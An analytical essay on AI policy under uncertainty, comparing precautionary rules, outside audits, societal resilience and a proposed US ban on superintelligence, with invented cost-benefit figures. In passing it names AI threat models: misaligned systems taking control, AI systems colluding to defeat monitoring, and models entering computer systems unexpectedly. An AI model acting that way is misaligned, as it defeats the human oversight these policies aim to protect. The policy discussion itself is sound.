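People who worry about AI often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that lack of proof is not a good reason to delay protection against a grave danger. This is easy to accept, and it counters the argument for waiting until we are certain. But it isn't enough to determine which protection to choose or how much to spend on it.

A stronger form forbids any course of action that might lead to catastrophe. Applied strictly, it can rule out all of a government's options, including doing nothing. Restricting access to AI might help a small group seize power, spreading access might help misaligned systems take control, and doing nothing leaves both dangers in place. Monitoring could also fail if the systems collude.

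Maximin avoids the contradiction because it compares the worst outcomes instead of forbidding them all. But it can require large sacrifices for tiny gains. Suppose that without a ban on powerful AI, the outcome is worth 0 if AI is safe and −100 if it is catastrophic. A weak ban would change these values to −50 and −99. Maximin favours the ban because −99 is better than −100. Minimax regret favours having no ban, because the maximum regret is 50 with the ban and only 1 without it.

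Minimax regret is a moderate form of precaution only while the stakes are similar in size. If the catastrophe is worth −1,000,000 and a ban would halve that loss, not banning has a greatest regret of about 500,000, while banning still has a greatest regret of 50. The rule then selects the ban even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. But if the ban could itself cause a catastrophe worth −1,000,000 that would not have happened otherwise, the greatest regret of banning rises to about 1,000,000, twice that of not banning. The rule then rejects the ban, however improbable that second catastrophe is.

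When extinction is among the possible outcomes, the choice under minimax regret can therefore depend entirely on which far-fetched possibilities someone has included. The rule is a reasonable guide when every policy has moderate effects, as in the choice between restricting, spreading and monitoring. For costly measures, policymakers need at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is and how much the measure would reduce that likelihood.

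### Audits and resilience

Some measures are easy enough to adopt, or useful against enough dangers, that people who disagree about how AI could cause harm can still support them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026, six companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then.

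Someone who fears misaligned AI and someone who fears misuse can both want an outside auditor, because both dangers are harder to deal with if only the company building the AI knows about them. An auditor may also find evidence about which danger is more serious, which would help with later decisions that depend on the answer.

The two would give the auditor different instructions, though, because even a measure with broad support has to be made specific when somebody carries it out. The controls the companies promised are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor who checked only those controls could miss a customer using a model to design a weapon, or an executive using one to gain power.

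Audits also reduce the risk only if companies act on the findings. The accord does not force them to. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites the news site Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". This is a reason to expect less from the audits, but the case for having them is almost as strong, because they cost so little compared with the possible harm.

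Societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, also helps against many routes to harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment. They consider resilience the most neglected part of that portfolio and want it to become central. Defences against pandemics, for example, are useful whether a virus comes from a misaligned AI, a terrorist or nature, so most people can support them without believing any particular story about AI.

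Making resilience central to AI policy is more controversial than including it. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, to limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, there will usually be time to notice harm and adapt. An essay on the same approach, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, admits that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change, so the case for resilience against misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence could defeat everyone, resilience would not protect anyone. People who disagree about AI can still support some spending on resilience, but putting it ahead of alignment requires a definite view of how dangerous AI will become and how quickly.

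### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would go much further. According to their summary, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

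To see why such a bill needs a stronger case than audits do, let p be the probability of a catastrophe that would be as bad as losing L, and suppose that a measure costs c and removes a share r of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than c, or

p > c / (r × L).

The figures below are invented, with L set at 10,000.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost if the risk is above |
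|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| A temporary pause | 20 | 5% | 4% |
| A ban that every leading country joins | 500 | 50% | 10% |
| A ban that rival countries ignore | 500 | 5% | 100% |

On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 5%, as Carlsmith did in 2021, should support the audits and the pause but not a ban. At 15%, they should support a ban that every leading country joins. A ban that rivals ignore is not justified even if catastrophe is certain without it. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show that it would work and that people would not lose too much by giving up the technology's benefits, as well as that AI is dangerous.

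The bill's definition of superintelligence affects both its drawbacks and its effectiveness. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This could include many useful systems that endanger nobody. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to the danger, but regulators would have to recognise that a system had this ability before anyone used it.

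Supporters of the bill answer the demand for a detailed case with "You hit the brakes" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This answer has some merit, since a driver in fog doesn't need to know what is ahead before slowing down. If every route to disaster requires superintelligence, preventing superintelligence blocks them all, and nobody has to know which one would have led to disaster. A ban therefore needs less agreement about routes than research on any single danger does.

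But some of the routes that Sotala describes need only AI that is very good at cyberwarfare, biology or manipulation. The bill would block these only if its definition or the new agency's rules covered such systems. If the danger is a human seizure of power, giving one government control over who may build advanced AI could make it worse. Slowing development is also safe only if other countries slow down too. Sanders and Casar recognise this last problem, and their bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Whether other countries would agree depends on specific political facts, which can't be inferred from a general argument that AI is dangerous.

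The pause is easier to defend than the permanent ban. It sacrifices less, Congress could end it if it proved a mistake, and researchers could use the time to find out which dangers are real. Someone who is sure only that the risk is more than a few per cent could reasonably vote for the pause and wait for better evidence before voting for the ban.
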